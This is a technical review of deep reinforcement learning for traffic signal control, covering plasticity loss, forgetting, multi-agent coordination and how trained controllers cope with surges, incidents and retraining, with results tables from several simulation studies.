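Policy-gradient methods can also become unstable as they explore less. When the action is a number, such as the length of a green, PPO usually draws it from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, σ, sets how widely the controller explores. Training tends to shrink σ. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ as σ approaches zero, and the curvature of the objective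 at least as fast as 1/σ². Because the largest stable training step is inversely proportional to the curvature, a controller whose σ has shrunk from eight seconds to two would need steps 16 times smaller.

After a change, such a controller tries few alternatives and tends to overshoot when it updates its weights. Grieco and colleagues suggest making the learning rate proportional to σ². Their theory doesn't cover controllers that choose among a fixed list of phases, and their experiments used robots.

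### Forgetting the old pattern

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of neural networks to rapidly lose earlier learning when they train on something new. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because the loss was far worse than in humans.

While a signal controller trains on evening peak traffic, its training loss measures only evening errors, so its response to morning traffic can get worse without raising the loss. The next morning, it may respond to westbound queues as it would in the evening.

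Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated car that had to learn four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. The tasks differed only in the angle of the parking space. Success at the first task collapsed as soon as the second began for both PPO and Drama, an algorithm that trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment. SAC kept its success at the first task until about step 1.25 million. Its replay memory held a million interactions, so by then the first task made up only a quarter of the stored data, and the share was falling.

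When the tasks alternated at random, all three algorithms learned them about as well as they did separately. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks, and the order of training caused the forgetting. Replay keeps training the network on old data, which protects old skills but also slows adaptation. A 58-day memory would always contain data from weekday peaks but would no longer contain data from last winter's snow.

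Another defence is to make important weights harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how much that task depended on the weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With PPO, EWC helped only a little. Nolle and colleagues measured how much performance on each earlier task changed, on average, from the end of its training to the end of the whole sequence. The change was −0.90 without EWC and −0.76 with the best settings. A larger λ made earlier training less helpful for later tasks.

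Evidence closer to traffic is more encouraging, though none of it concerns traffic signals. *Continual Learning for Adaptable Car-Following in Dynamic Traffic Environments* (2024) applies EWC and a similar method to models of how one vehicle follows another. After training on three datasets in turn, the models had smaller errors than the baseline and no collisions. In wireless communication, *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting in Jamming Mitigation* (2024) shows a controller forgetting old jamming patterns as it learns new ones. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, prevented this. A signal controller using PackNet would need to know which traffic pattern was present to choose the right part of the network.

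### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity, which is separate from forgetting. The best-known demonstration is in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). In one test, a network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, then two others, and so on through thousands of pairs of equal difficulty. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

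Their reinforcement-learning test used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk while the floor's friction changed every two million steps. Averaged over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change and worse after each later one. PPO also failed when friction never changed. Performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, the rest had become more alike, and the weights had kept growing.

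A controller at a single junction would take almost six months to make three million decisions. A simulator can run them much faster, so the controller could lose plasticity in training, before it controls real traffic. It is an open question whether signal controllers lose plasticity after a similar number of steps.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that networks can rely too heavily on their earliest experience. They let a SAC agent collect 100 interactions, trained it on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new interactions. In a second test, an agent that made nine training updates per step learned poorly. A new network given that agent's stored data learned quickly, so the data were good enough, but the old network had become unable to use them.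 Similarly, a signal controller that makes thousands of updates on a quiet first week could learn poorly from the first serious jam.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *AltNet* (2025) calls the precise cause unknown, and Grieco and colleagues point out that many proposed explanations have counterexamples. For PPO with numerical actions, they suggest the shrinking σ as the cause. Wu and colleagues instead blame the fading signal from new data and a loss of variety in how the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. These explanations apply to different algorithms, so they could all be partly right.

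Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity directly by giving the network a small random change to fit and recording the fraction of the error it could remove in a fixed number of updates. Plasticity fell most early in training. Sensor noise increased the loss of plasticity on a difficult running task but reduced it on an easier one, perhaps because noise stopped the network from settling too soon on simple behaviour. In the hardest setting, diverging value estimates did more damage than gradual plasticity loss.

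### Congestion that dominates the training loss

Rewards at a junction vary widely between quiet and busy periods. Ten waiting vehicles add 50 seconds to total waiting time between two decisions, and 200 vehicles add 1,000. If the network's errors grow in proportion, a typical error might be 2 in quiet traffic and 40 in a jam. The training loss squares these errors, giving 4 and 1,600, so even if only one sample in twenty comes from a jam, jams account for about 95% of the loss. The gradient is proportional to the error rather than its square, so jams contribute about half of the total gradient magnitude.

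When a jam follows a long period of light traffic, the large errors it produces change the network's weights substantially. The same weights determine how the controller responds to light traffic, so after the jam it may time the signals poorly at night.

Each obvious correction has a drawback. Limiting rewards to a narrow range, as in the Atari experiments, would give a bad queue and complete gridlock the same reward. Dividing rewards by the number of vehicles changes the goal from reducing total delay to reducing average delay. Rescaling them by a running average shifts the training target whenever traffic changes. Leaving the rewards large is also risky. If the reward is minus the number of queued vehicles, a lasting queue of 200 has a value near −20,000 when γ is 0.99. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite earlier work in which fitting targets with a large offset caused especially severe loss of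 plasticity. That evidence is indirect, and the size of the effect at a real junction will depend on the reward design.

### Resets and other repairs

The simplest way to repair a network that has stopped learning is to replace some of its weights with new random ones. Nikishin and colleagues did this at regular intervals and kept the replay memory, so the network could relearn quickly from old data.

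| Algorithm and tasks | Part reset, and how often | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last layer, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots using sensor readings | Everything, every 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots using images | Last three of seven layers, every 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

Emptying the memory as well as resetting the network greatly harmed performance. Even with a full memory, a controller reset on a live road would perform worse while it relearned. In one of the robot tasks, performance took a few thousand steps to recover, and 3,000 decisions at a junction take over four hours. *AltNet* describes an existing method, Reset Deep Ensembles, that keeps several networks and resets one at a time. The others could keep running the signals while the reset one relearns.

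Dohare and colleagues use a gentler reset called continual backpropagation. It scores each unit by how much it contributes to the next layer and replaces the least useful ones at a very low rate. In one image test, it replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. Each new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't abruptly change the network's output. With this method and a slight penalty on large weights, PPO largely kept its ability to adapt as the friction changed.

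That penalty, L2 regularisation, pulls all weights towards zero. A variant pulls them towards their values at the start of training, when the network could still learn easily. Either can make the controller perform worse if it is too strong. In the ant experiment with constant friction, L2 regularisation alone reduced the collapse but kept the weights so small that the agent could not settle on good behaviour.

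The evidence on normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, is mixed. Dohare and colleagues found that it increased the loss of plasticity. *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark of remedies, counts layer normalisation as highly effective, and Gallici, Fellows and Ellis (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, prove that it can make bootstrapped learning from off-policy data converge without a target network or a replay memory. These findings may disagree because normalisation mainly stops values from diverging, a problem that image classification doesn't have. Bordne and Biedenkapp's results fit this explanation. In their tests, layer normalisation kept values under control but allowed some loss of plasticity, and resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at every level of sensor noise. When the noise affected the robot's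 actions instead, resets with layer normalisation did better.

### Keeping old skills while learning new ones

Most remedies favour either old skills or new learning. EWC and a large replay memory protect what the network has learned but slow its response to new conditions. Resets and recent-data sampling speed up that response but protect less of the earlier learning. The better choice depends on how the environment changes.

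Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, compared the two approaches under gradual change. They varied the body mass of simulated robots along a noisy wave, so earlier conditions kept returning, and in a navigation task they varied how often the floor made the agent slip. Methods that protected old learning, including EWC, consistently beat resets and continual backpropagation. The ant experiment, where friction changed abruptly, is usually taken to show the opposite, that the ability to relearn matters most.

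The best method keeps a chain of copies of the weights that change at different speeds. Ordinary training updates the fastest copy. After each update, every copy moves slightly towards its neighbours, and the slower copies move least. A brief disturbance changes the fast copy, and the slower ones then pull it back. A lasting change gradually reaches the slower copies. Six or more slow copies generally did better than three. Larger ordinary networks did not match the result, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement.

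Chua and colleagues got the best results under large changes by applying this method to successor features, which are predictions of the situations the agent will meet, rather than to action values. When the mass varied only mildly, the method worked better on action values. It needs plain gradient descent, because the adaptive optimisers used in most deep reinforcement learning disturb the separation of speeds. Chua and colleagues inferred adaptation from performance and did not measure plasticity directly.

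An ordinary week of traffic resembles their experiment because demand rises and falls smoothly and the same peaks return. A new bypass is more like the sudden change of floor that the ant faced.

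## What happens when neighbouring signals all learn at once?

Even if demand is constant and every road stays open, a signal's environment changes whenever a neighbour updates its policy. Suppose a signal gives its side street a green for the next five seconds. If the neighbour upstream is releasing traffic at that moment, the main-road queue grows with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. If the neighbour releases traffic a quarter of the time in this state, the queue grows with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. If training then raises the neighbour's share to three quarters, the probability becomes 0.70. In general, with b for the neighbour's action and πₙ for its policy,

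P(s′ | s, a) = Σ πₙ(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over b. The last term describes the physical behaviour of traffic and stays fixed, but πₙ changes with every update.

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a fixed MDP, so it doesn't apply to a signal whose neighbours are also learning. DARLING's regret guarantee doesn't hold either, because neighbours update too often for its tests to tell one change from the next. In the simulations in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), every signal updated its policy after 120 decisions, or ten minutes of traffic. Dynamic regret also becomes harder to interpret, because when a signal adopts the best policy of the moment, its neighbours have a reason to change theirs.

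### Two signals that never match

Two adjacent signals, A and B, each choose between a north–south and a west–east green. Both receive a reward of 1 if their greens match and 0 otherwise. A starts on north–south and B on west–east. In each round, both simultaneously choose the best response to the other's last choice. A moves to west–east and B to north–south, so their greens still differ. They swap back in the next round and continue this way forever, always receiving 0.

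Each signal's choice would have been correct if the other had not changed. Each had also observed the other's last choice, but that doesn't help when the other is about to change it. If A switches first and B waits, they match after one update and neither gains by switching again. If each signal instead randomly keeps its old choice half the time, they match after two rounds on average.

Signals can also settle on policies that give poor results. Suppose two signals each get a reward of 1 when both show north–south, 2 when both show west–east, and 0 when they differ. If both show north–south, they will stay there, because either would get 0 by switching alone, even though they are getting half the reward they could.

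### Independent learning and its first repairs

The simplest way to control many junctions is independent learning, in which each signal runs its own single-agent algorithm and treats the other signals as part of the traffic. This works for a network of any size, whereas a central controller must choose among every combination of phases. The 25-junction grid that Chu and colleagues simulated, with five phases per junction, has 5²⁵ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁷.

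Chu and colleagues kept one learner per junction and made two changes to an actor-critic method, in which a value network (the critic) helps to train the policy. First, each signal received the probabilities its neighbours had given to their phases one step earlier. Traffic changes little in five seconds, so a neighbour's last policy is a good guide to its current one. Second, the reward gave less weight to distant junctions. With a discount of 0.75 per junction, a direct neighbour's reward counts for 75% and that of a junction four junctions away for 32%.

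On the grid, where the reward was negative and fell as queues and waiting increased, this method scored −414. Independent actor-critic agents scored −845, a greedy rule that served the phase with the most approaching vehicles scored −972, and independent Q-learning with a linear model scored −1,409, although it had looked as good as the best method during training. Independent deep Q-learning failed to learn.

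On a simulated network of 30 signals in Monaco, average delay at junctions was 23.5 seconds per vehicle with the new method, 60.7 with independent actor-critic agents and 65.5 with the greedy rule. The independent agents' delay peaked at 316 seconds, against 272 for the greedy rule. Chu and colleagues suggest that upstream junctions maximised their own flows and jammed the centre. The independent agents already observed traffic at neighbouring junctions and trained on a network-wide reward, so the new method's gain over them came from the two changes together, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

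### Four junctions with constant demand

In *Multiple intersections traffic signal control based on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2023) added remedies one at a time on a simulated 2×2 grid. The baseline was a separate deep Q-network at each junction. Vehicles arrived at a constant average rate, so apart from random variation in arrivals, only the signals' own learning changed the environment.

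| Controller | Average travel time (s) | Standard deviation over the last 20 training results (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent deep Q-networks | 167.59 | 2.74 |
| + traffic readings from neighbours | 156.95 | 1.62 |
| + reward that includes neighbours | 145.89 | 1.62 |
| + less weight on outdated experience | 143.91 | 0.78 |

The last remedy deals with outdated samples in the replay memory. For each sample, the program measures the divergence d between the signal's policy when the sample was stored and its policy now, then scales the training error in proportion to e^(−d). If a signal used to choose between two phases with probabilities of 90% and 10% and now does the reverse, d is about 1.76 and e^(−d) is about 0.17. Because d measures change in the signal's own policy rather than its neighbours', it is only an indirect measure of how much the environment has changed.

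The remedy that most directly targeted non-stationarity cut travel time by only 1.4%, though it halved the variation between results. Most of the improvement came from observing neighbouring traffic and taking neighbours' queues into account. On a network this small, the shifting environment seems to have made training less steady without greatly worsening the final result.

### Rewards that include the neighbours

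A signal that sends ten vehicles into a crowded link shortens its own queue by ten and lengthens its neighbour's by ten. A reward based only on its own queue improves, while a reward based on both queues does not. *Learning Scalable Multi-Agent Coordination by Spatial Differentiation for Traffic Signal Control* (2020) found that training with rewards adjusted for coordination worked far better than independent Q-learning.

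A reward that covers more junctions is not always better, because it is noisier. If each junction's reward fluctuates independently by about the same amount, the total over 196 junctions fluctuates 14 times as much as one junction's reward, while the effect of one signal's action stays the same size. Liu and colleagues treat a signal and its direct neighbours as a team and use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each member with its average contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble. When demand varied on the 2×2 grid, this reward gave an average travel time of 179 seconds, compared with 193 for a reward averaged over the whole grid.

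### Shared information in training, local decisions on the road

A simulator can give the critic information that no single junction would have. The critic is used only during training, so each signal can later run on its own readings. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. Li and colleagues give the critic every signal's actions as well as the traffic state. Given those actions, the transition probabilities no longer depend on any signal's policy, since the neighbour's action b in the formula above is known. The value of a state still depends on what the neighbours will do later, so this reduces the instability but doesn't remove it.

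On a simulated network in Montgomery County, Maryland, this method gave an average delay of 5.2 seconds per vehicle. A single deep Q-network controlling all the junctions gave 9.06, the single-agent algorithm the method is based on gave 13.4, and fixed-time signals gave 21.2. These figures come from each method's best episode, so they are weak evidence of reliability.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the critic more cleanly in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*. They simulated five closely spaced signals on a road in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and trained two versions of PPO that differed only in whether the critic saw the whole network. In both versions, each signal received readings from its direct neighbours.

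| Controller | Travel time at peak (s) | Travel time off-peak (s) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a network-wide critic | 230.58 | 124.37 |
| Independent PPO | 298.43 | 134.20 |
| Max-pressure control | 265.79 | 126.57 |

Independent PPO did worse than max-pressure control at both times of day, and the shared critic was enough to reverse that. Huang and colleagues attribute the worse performance to neighbouring signals updating at the same time and to the difficulty of telling which signal caused an improvement. The comparison cannot separate these two causes.

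In the 2020 study of coordination rewards, independent learners converged more reliably than QMIX, which trains a joint value model, probably because the joint model had too many dimensions to learn.

### One set of weights for 196 signals

Many controllers for large networks use the same neural network at every junction. Each update then draws on experience from all the junctions, and the signals cannot learn separate, incompatible rules. If A and B in the example shared weights, received identical readings and chose without randomness, they would pick the same green from the start. However, they could never earn a reward for picking opposite greens.

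In *CoordLight*, Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a shared neural network on simulations of up to 196 junctions. The critic also received the neighbours' current actions, and the reward included queues on the roads leading out of each junction. They compared it with SocialLight, an earlier method that estimates each signal's contribution to its neighbourhood. On the New York network of 196 signals, average travel time was 748 seconds with CoordLight, 772 with SocialLight, 1,180 with max-pressure control and 1,507 with fixed-time signals. With about 50% more vehicles, it was 1,039 seconds with CoordLight, 1,107 with SocialLight, 1,536 with max-pressure control and 1,660 with fixed-time signals.

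These results show that learned control can work at this scale, but they don't measure the benefit of sharing weights, because SocialLight shares them too. The test networks also suit weight sharing, since every junction has four incoming roads with three lanes each. Where layouts differ, shared weights tend to produce average behaviour that suits no junction well, according to *HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Sharing remains common in smaller studies, including *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), which trains one policy for a 3×3 grid.

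### Taking turns

HALight gives each junction its own network. In each round of training, the signals update one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the changes already made. Suppose signal A chose a certain green with probability 0.4 when the training data was collected, and A's update has raised that to 0.6. When signal B updates, it gives the moment when A chose that green 1.5 times its usual weight, because that choice is now 1.5 times as likely. HALight follows a method with a proof that joint performance does not get worse from one round to the next. Hu and colleagues can extend the theory to HALight only when every signal has full information, which real detectors do not provide.

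Hu and colleagues tested HALight on two simulated networks from Hangzhou, with nine and sixteen signals. On the nine-signal network with heavy demand and complete readings, average travel time was 212 seconds with fixed-time signals and 190 with a deep Q-network with shared weights. They report that HALight beat its rivals on both networks in traffic efficiency and convergence. HALight also lets neighbours exchange messages, so staggering may explain only part of the gain.

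Staggering updates becomes harder as the traffic network grows, because each signal multiplies together the corrections for all the signals updated before it. With sixteen signals, the last has fifteen corrections. If each were 1.2, a sample's weight would be about 15, and if each were 0.8, about 0.04. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) limits the combined correction, which reduces noise but weakens the assurance of joint improvement. Staggering also conflicts with sharing neural network weights, since updating one signal would change all the others.

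A simpler option is for every signal to make smaller updates. Chu and colleagues note that this makes each signal's training data more consistent but slows convergence. Independent PPO, which already limits the size of its updates, still performed poorly in Taoyuan, so smaller updates alone may not be enough.

### When the effect is large

Alegre et al. remark that other learning signals seemed a minor obstacle on their sixteen-signal grid, though they expected a clearer effect in more complex settings. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) similarly concludes that independent learners can coordinate in simple environments, and that communication matters more when junctions are close together and traffic is highly dynamic.

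Heavy traffic strengthens the link between junctions, because queues can reach back to the previous signal. In Taoyuan, the shared critic cut travel time by 23% at peak, with about 4,800 vehicles an hour, but by only 7% off-peak, with about 1,800. The controllers had trained only on peak traffic, so part of this difference may be due to unfamiliar off-peak conditions. Chu and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their grid, where independent agents slowed the growth in delay until congestion built up, then failed to recover.

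Network size alone may have less effect than expected. Compared with independent learners, the method of Liu and colleagues cut travel time by 14% on four junctions, 12% on twelve and 11% on sixteen, although the independent algorithm was not the same in every test. A junction on a grid has at most four direct neighbours, however large the grid is. Size has more effect on the remedies, because network-wide rewards and staggered corrections both become noisier with each added signal. Liu and colleagues give no result for independent learners on the 196-signal network, so their study doesn't show how large the effect is there.

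*Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) argues instead that signal control is fundamentally a single-agent problem and that dividing it among many agents adds needless complexity. A central learner would remove this source of change. But the central deep Q-network in Montgomery County did worse than the coordinated agents. In the New York tests by Liu and colleagues, a method that searched for the best joint action took 2,187 seconds, compared with 1,950 for fixed-time signals. Both are older designs, so these results don't rule out a better central controller.

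The problem largely disappears once every signal runs a frozen policy. It returns if the signals keep learning after deployment, or if engineers retrain one junction but not its neighbours, whose policies were trained on arrival patterns that the retrained signal no longer produces.

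## How do trained signal controllers perform when demand, roads or sensors suddenly change?

A frozen policy no longer disturbs its neighbours by continuing to learn, but its weights also stay the same when a concert ends, a lorry breaks down or a detector stops working. Researchers study these cases in simulation because a road authority cannot repeat the same crash under two controllers on a real street.

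Researchers use two kinds of test to see how trained signal controllers handle sudden changes. In a between-run test, they train a controller under one set of conditions and then run it in a new simulation under another. In a mid-run test, conditions change while the simulation is running, so the controller also has to deal with the queues that build up during the change.

### What a short surge leaves behind

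Suppose demand exceeds a junction's capacity by 300 vehicles an hour for 20 minutes. At the end of the surge, 100 vehicles are waiting. If the junction then has spare capacity of 200 vehicles an hour, the queue takes another 30 minutes to clear. The queue averages 50 vehicles over the full 50 minutes, so the total delay is 2,500 vehicle-minutes, and 60% of it comes after the surge has ended.

Suppose the controller splits the green time slightly badly throughout, which cuts capacity by 100 vehicles an hour. Excess demand rises to 400 vehicles an hour, the queue reaches 133 vehicles, and only 100 vehicles an hour of spare capacity remains to clear it. Clearing the queue takes 80 minutes instead of 30, and total delay rises to about 6,700 vehicle-minutes. The lost capacity is 5% of the junction's 2,000 vehicles an hour, but it multiplies the delay by 2.7.

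A between-run test measures how well a policy suits conditions that are already in place. Because only the conditions differ from training, researchers can attribute any change in performance to them. But the simulation usually starts with empty roads, and researchers discard the first few minutes, so the test leaves out the moment of change and any queue it causes. A mid-run test includes both, but its average depends on when the simulation stops. In the first example, a simulation that stopped when the surge ended would record 1,000 of the 2,500 vehicle-minutes.

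### Unfamiliar demand in a fresh run

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) reports a between-run test on a simulated junction where a main road meets a smaller cross street, with the eight-phase layout that real signal controllers use. The PPO controller received the number of vehicles in each lane and the elapsed green time.

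One model was trained on a single origin–destination pattern, A, which sets how many vehicles travel between each entry and exit, and another was trained on three patterns, A, B and C. They were compared with a simulated actuated signal whose timings were optimised separately for each test pattern. This favours the actuated signal, because a real one can't be retimed in advance for an unexpected pattern.

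On pattern A, both models reduced average delay by 11% to 32% compared with the actuated signal, depending on the traffic movement. Training on three patterns took longer, with rewards settling after about 1,250 simulated hours instead of about 500, but performance on the familiar pattern was only slightly worse.

Kwesiga and colleagues then tested both models on patterns D, E and F, which neither had been trained on. They measured how different two patterns were on a scale where 0 means identical.

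| Test pattern | Dissimilarity to A | Dissimilarity to the closest of A, B and C | Model trained on A | Model trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Beat the actuated signal on most movements | Beat it on most movements |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Weaker on the busier movements | Stronger on the busier movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | Worse than the actuated signal on eastbound traffic | Beat it on most movements |

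The model trained only on A did worse as the test pattern became less like A. The three-pattern model was more robust, but its delays were slightly longer than the actuated signal's on two left turns in pattern D. Those turns carry only 60 vehicles an hour each, and the reward is based on total delay, so they had little influence on training.

Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that the three-pattern model is robust even to highly dissimilar demand, but by their own measure every test pattern was within 0.349 of at least one training pattern. The experiment therefore shows that varied training helps a controller handle demand fairly close to a pattern it was trained on, but not how the model would handle demand unlike all three. The researchers also kept every pattern between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity, which excludes the severe overload that can follow a stadium event or a crash.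 Other methods, such as the one in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, weight training towards the worst mixtures of demand.

Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a PPO controller on simulated weekday traffic based on vehicle counts from a junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road. The controller then ran with frozen weights on traffic from the local weekend, Friday and Saturday, when midday prayers and lighter commuting change the pattern. Alsaqabi also scaled weekday demand up and down by 15%.

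| Simulated traffic | Fixed-time (s) | Actuated (s) | Weekday-trained PPO (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical weekday | 50.69 | 41.52 | 27.22 |
| Weekday, 15% less traffic | 43.34 | 35.75 | 26.31 |
| Weekday, 15% more traffic | 52.11 | 46.78 | 29.43 |
| Friday | 44.47 | 34.67 | 25.94 |
| Saturday | 48.56 | 40.19 | 26.61 |

The learned controller reduced average stopped time per vehicle by 25% on Friday and 34% on Saturday compared with the actuated signal, about as much as on a weekday. However, weekend traffic was unfamiliar but not harder to manage, since all three controllers had shorter delays than on the weekday. The learned controller also had limited room for mistakes, because it only chose how long each green lasted, between 15 and 60 seconds, and could not reorder or skip phases.

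The actuated signal in this test set the length of each green in proportion to the queue. Most actuated signals instead extend a green as vehicles arrive, so the margin over an ordinary actuated signal may differ. Alsaqabi did not test incidents, sensor failures, bad weather or special events.

### Disruptions the controller has rehearsed

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) ran an early test of how deep controllers handle disruptions mid-run. They simulated one junction with four approaches of four lanes each, using demand from a real morning peak. A deep Q-network chose a phase every ten seconds. Each simulation lasted four hours, with a disruption during the middle two, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

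Researchers imitated the end of a concert north of a junction by multiplying the traffic arriving from the north by 2.5. They imitated a crash by blocking 50 metres of the leftmost lanes on the eastern approach.

In both cases, controllers trained only on ordinary mornings had much longer average travel times than controllers trained on the disruption, and their results varied far more between repetitions. In the worst cases of the crash scenario, travel time almost tripled. A likely reason is that errors compound. A surge produces queues longer than any in training, so the network's value estimates for them are unreliable, and a poor choice of phase then makes the queues longer still.

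Controllers that had trained on each disruption did much better. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

| Scenario | Fixed-time | Actuated | Deep Q-network trained on the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 341 | 300 | 202 |
| 30% less traffic | 220 | 171 | 168 |
| Traffic heading to an event | 380 | 304 | 238 |
| Traffic leaving an event | 414 | 319 | 306 |
| Blocked lanes | 402 | 324 | 258 |
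| No traffic from the east | 311 | 227 | 197 |

The trained controller's advantage over the actuated signal shrank from 33% on an ordinary morning to 4% when a crowd left an event, and that 4% was only about as large as the spread between repetitions. The advantage also almost disappeared in light traffic. The actuated signal ran on the simulator's default settings, so a well-tuned one might have reduced the advantage further.

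Rodrigues and Azevedo also tried a second design that could lengthen or shorten one green by five seconds at the end of each signal cycle. It averaged 459 seconds when the crowd left the event, worse than the fixed timetable, and tuning did not bring it level with the design that picked phases directly. Adjustments this small may be too slow for a sudden surge.

Every training run contained the same disruption, from the same direction, for the same two hours, so these results show how well a controller can handle the exact disruption it was trained on. A council could use such a controller for a stadium with regular matches, but the results don't show how it would handle crashes, which happen in different places each time.

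### Disruptions at random places and times

In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues simulated a 16-junction grid and four networks of 3 to 21 junctions from the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt. Each one-hour run contained two incidents, which blocked randomly chosen lanes at random times. Simulated drivers slowed down near an incident, and some took another route once they learned of it, so a blockage in one street also changed demand in others.

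They tested frozen policies of three kinds:

- independent deep Q-networks, one per junction
- MPLight, which uses the same network at every junction and works from pressure, the difference between incoming and outgoing queues
- FMA2C, in which regional manager agents set goals for the agents at individual junctions.

One study trained each kind of controller with and without incidents, then tested the policies in traffic with incidents. Training with incidents gave shorter travel times in only seven of the fifteen combinations of controller and network, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On the grid, deep Q-networks averaged 239 seconds with incident training and 235 without, with standard deviations above 80, while max-pressure control averaged 194 seconds.

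Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the agents overfitted to the particular incidents they trained on. Incidents also make training more erratic. On the grid, average travel time under the deep Q-networks typically changed by about 3 seconds from one training run to the next without incidents and by about 29 seconds with them. Some of that variation comes from differences between the incidents, since a two-lane blockage delays traffic more than a one-lane blockage under any controller.

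These runs capture the start of incidents but leave out much of the recovery. Incidents lasted about 34 minutes on average and could begin as late as 20 minutes before the simulation stopped. More than half of those that began that late would still have been blocking the road when the run ended.

*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight controllers under identical incidents. One of them, GNN-MPC, uses a learned model of traffic to compare possible phase sequences and replans every ten seconds. On the grid, the study tested four milder scenarios and a severe one, in which a road closed completely for the rest of the run. The table shows average travel time in seconds, over five runs, for one of the milder scenarios and the severe one.

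| Controller | Mild incidents | Severe incidents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 292 | 349 | 19% |
| Max-pressure | 162 | 282 | 74% |
| Independent deep Q-networks | 152 | 573 | 276% |
| Independent PPO | 160 | 341 | 113% |
| MPLight | 161 | 233 | 45% |
| FMA2C | 214 | 277 | 29% |
| CoSLight | 190 | 265 | 39% |
| GNN-MPC | 139 | 208 | 49% |

Good results under mild disruption did not predict good results under severe disruption. The deep Q-networks were the best of the five reinforcement-learning methods under mild incidents but the worst of all eight controllers under severe ones, where they did far worse than a fixed timetable. They also worsened to 220 seconds in another mild scenario, while max-pressure control stayed at 163.

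A fair comparison of controllers needs both the travel time and its percentage increase, because the percentage alone can be misleading. Fixed-time signals had the smallest increase, but mainly because their travel times were already long. With the road closed, travel time under MPLight was still almost two minutes shorter than under fixed-time signals.

The comparison is biased towards the reinforcement-learning methods, because Nguyen and colleagues trained each with and without incidents and reported the version that did better in the final tests. On the grid, four of the five methods did better when trained without incidents. On a 21-junction network from Ingolstadt, four of the five did better when trained with them. Each method had only one trained model, so an unlucky training run could partly explain the deep Q-networks' failure.

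On the Ingolstadt network, four of the five methods averaged between 308 and 340 seconds, close to max-pressure control at 310 and fixed-time signals at 333. The fifth, CoSLight, averaged 477. GNN-MPC averaged 233.

### Learning again after the change

If a frozen policy fails under new conditions, the controller could resume training. Rodrigues and Azevedo tried this with a controller that had trained on 40 ordinary mornings. They then switched it to mornings when a crowd leaves an event. The neural network's training error jumped, but within a couple of simulated runs the controller matched one that had trained on the event from the start.

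This recovery is fast for reinforcement learning, but it takes a couple of four-hour runs, each containing a complete event. On a real road, the crowd would have gone home before the controller recovered. The faster recovery is useful for repeated events, since the controller could carry what it learned from one match to the next.

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with random incidents, and recovery was much less reliable. When incidents began on the grid, the deep Q-networks' average travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. It came down gradually as training continued but remained very volatile. Travel times under MPLight and FMA2C rose less at first, by about 60 and 25 seconds, but both controllers got worse with further training.

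On the Ingolstadt network, FMA2C adapted to the incidents and settled at about 303 seconds, compared with 334 for the greedy rule that serves the phase with the most approaching vehicles. Its further training lasted 1,400 one-hour runs, or 58 days of traffic. The deep Q-networks failed to adapt there, and MPLight had not converged even before the incidents began.

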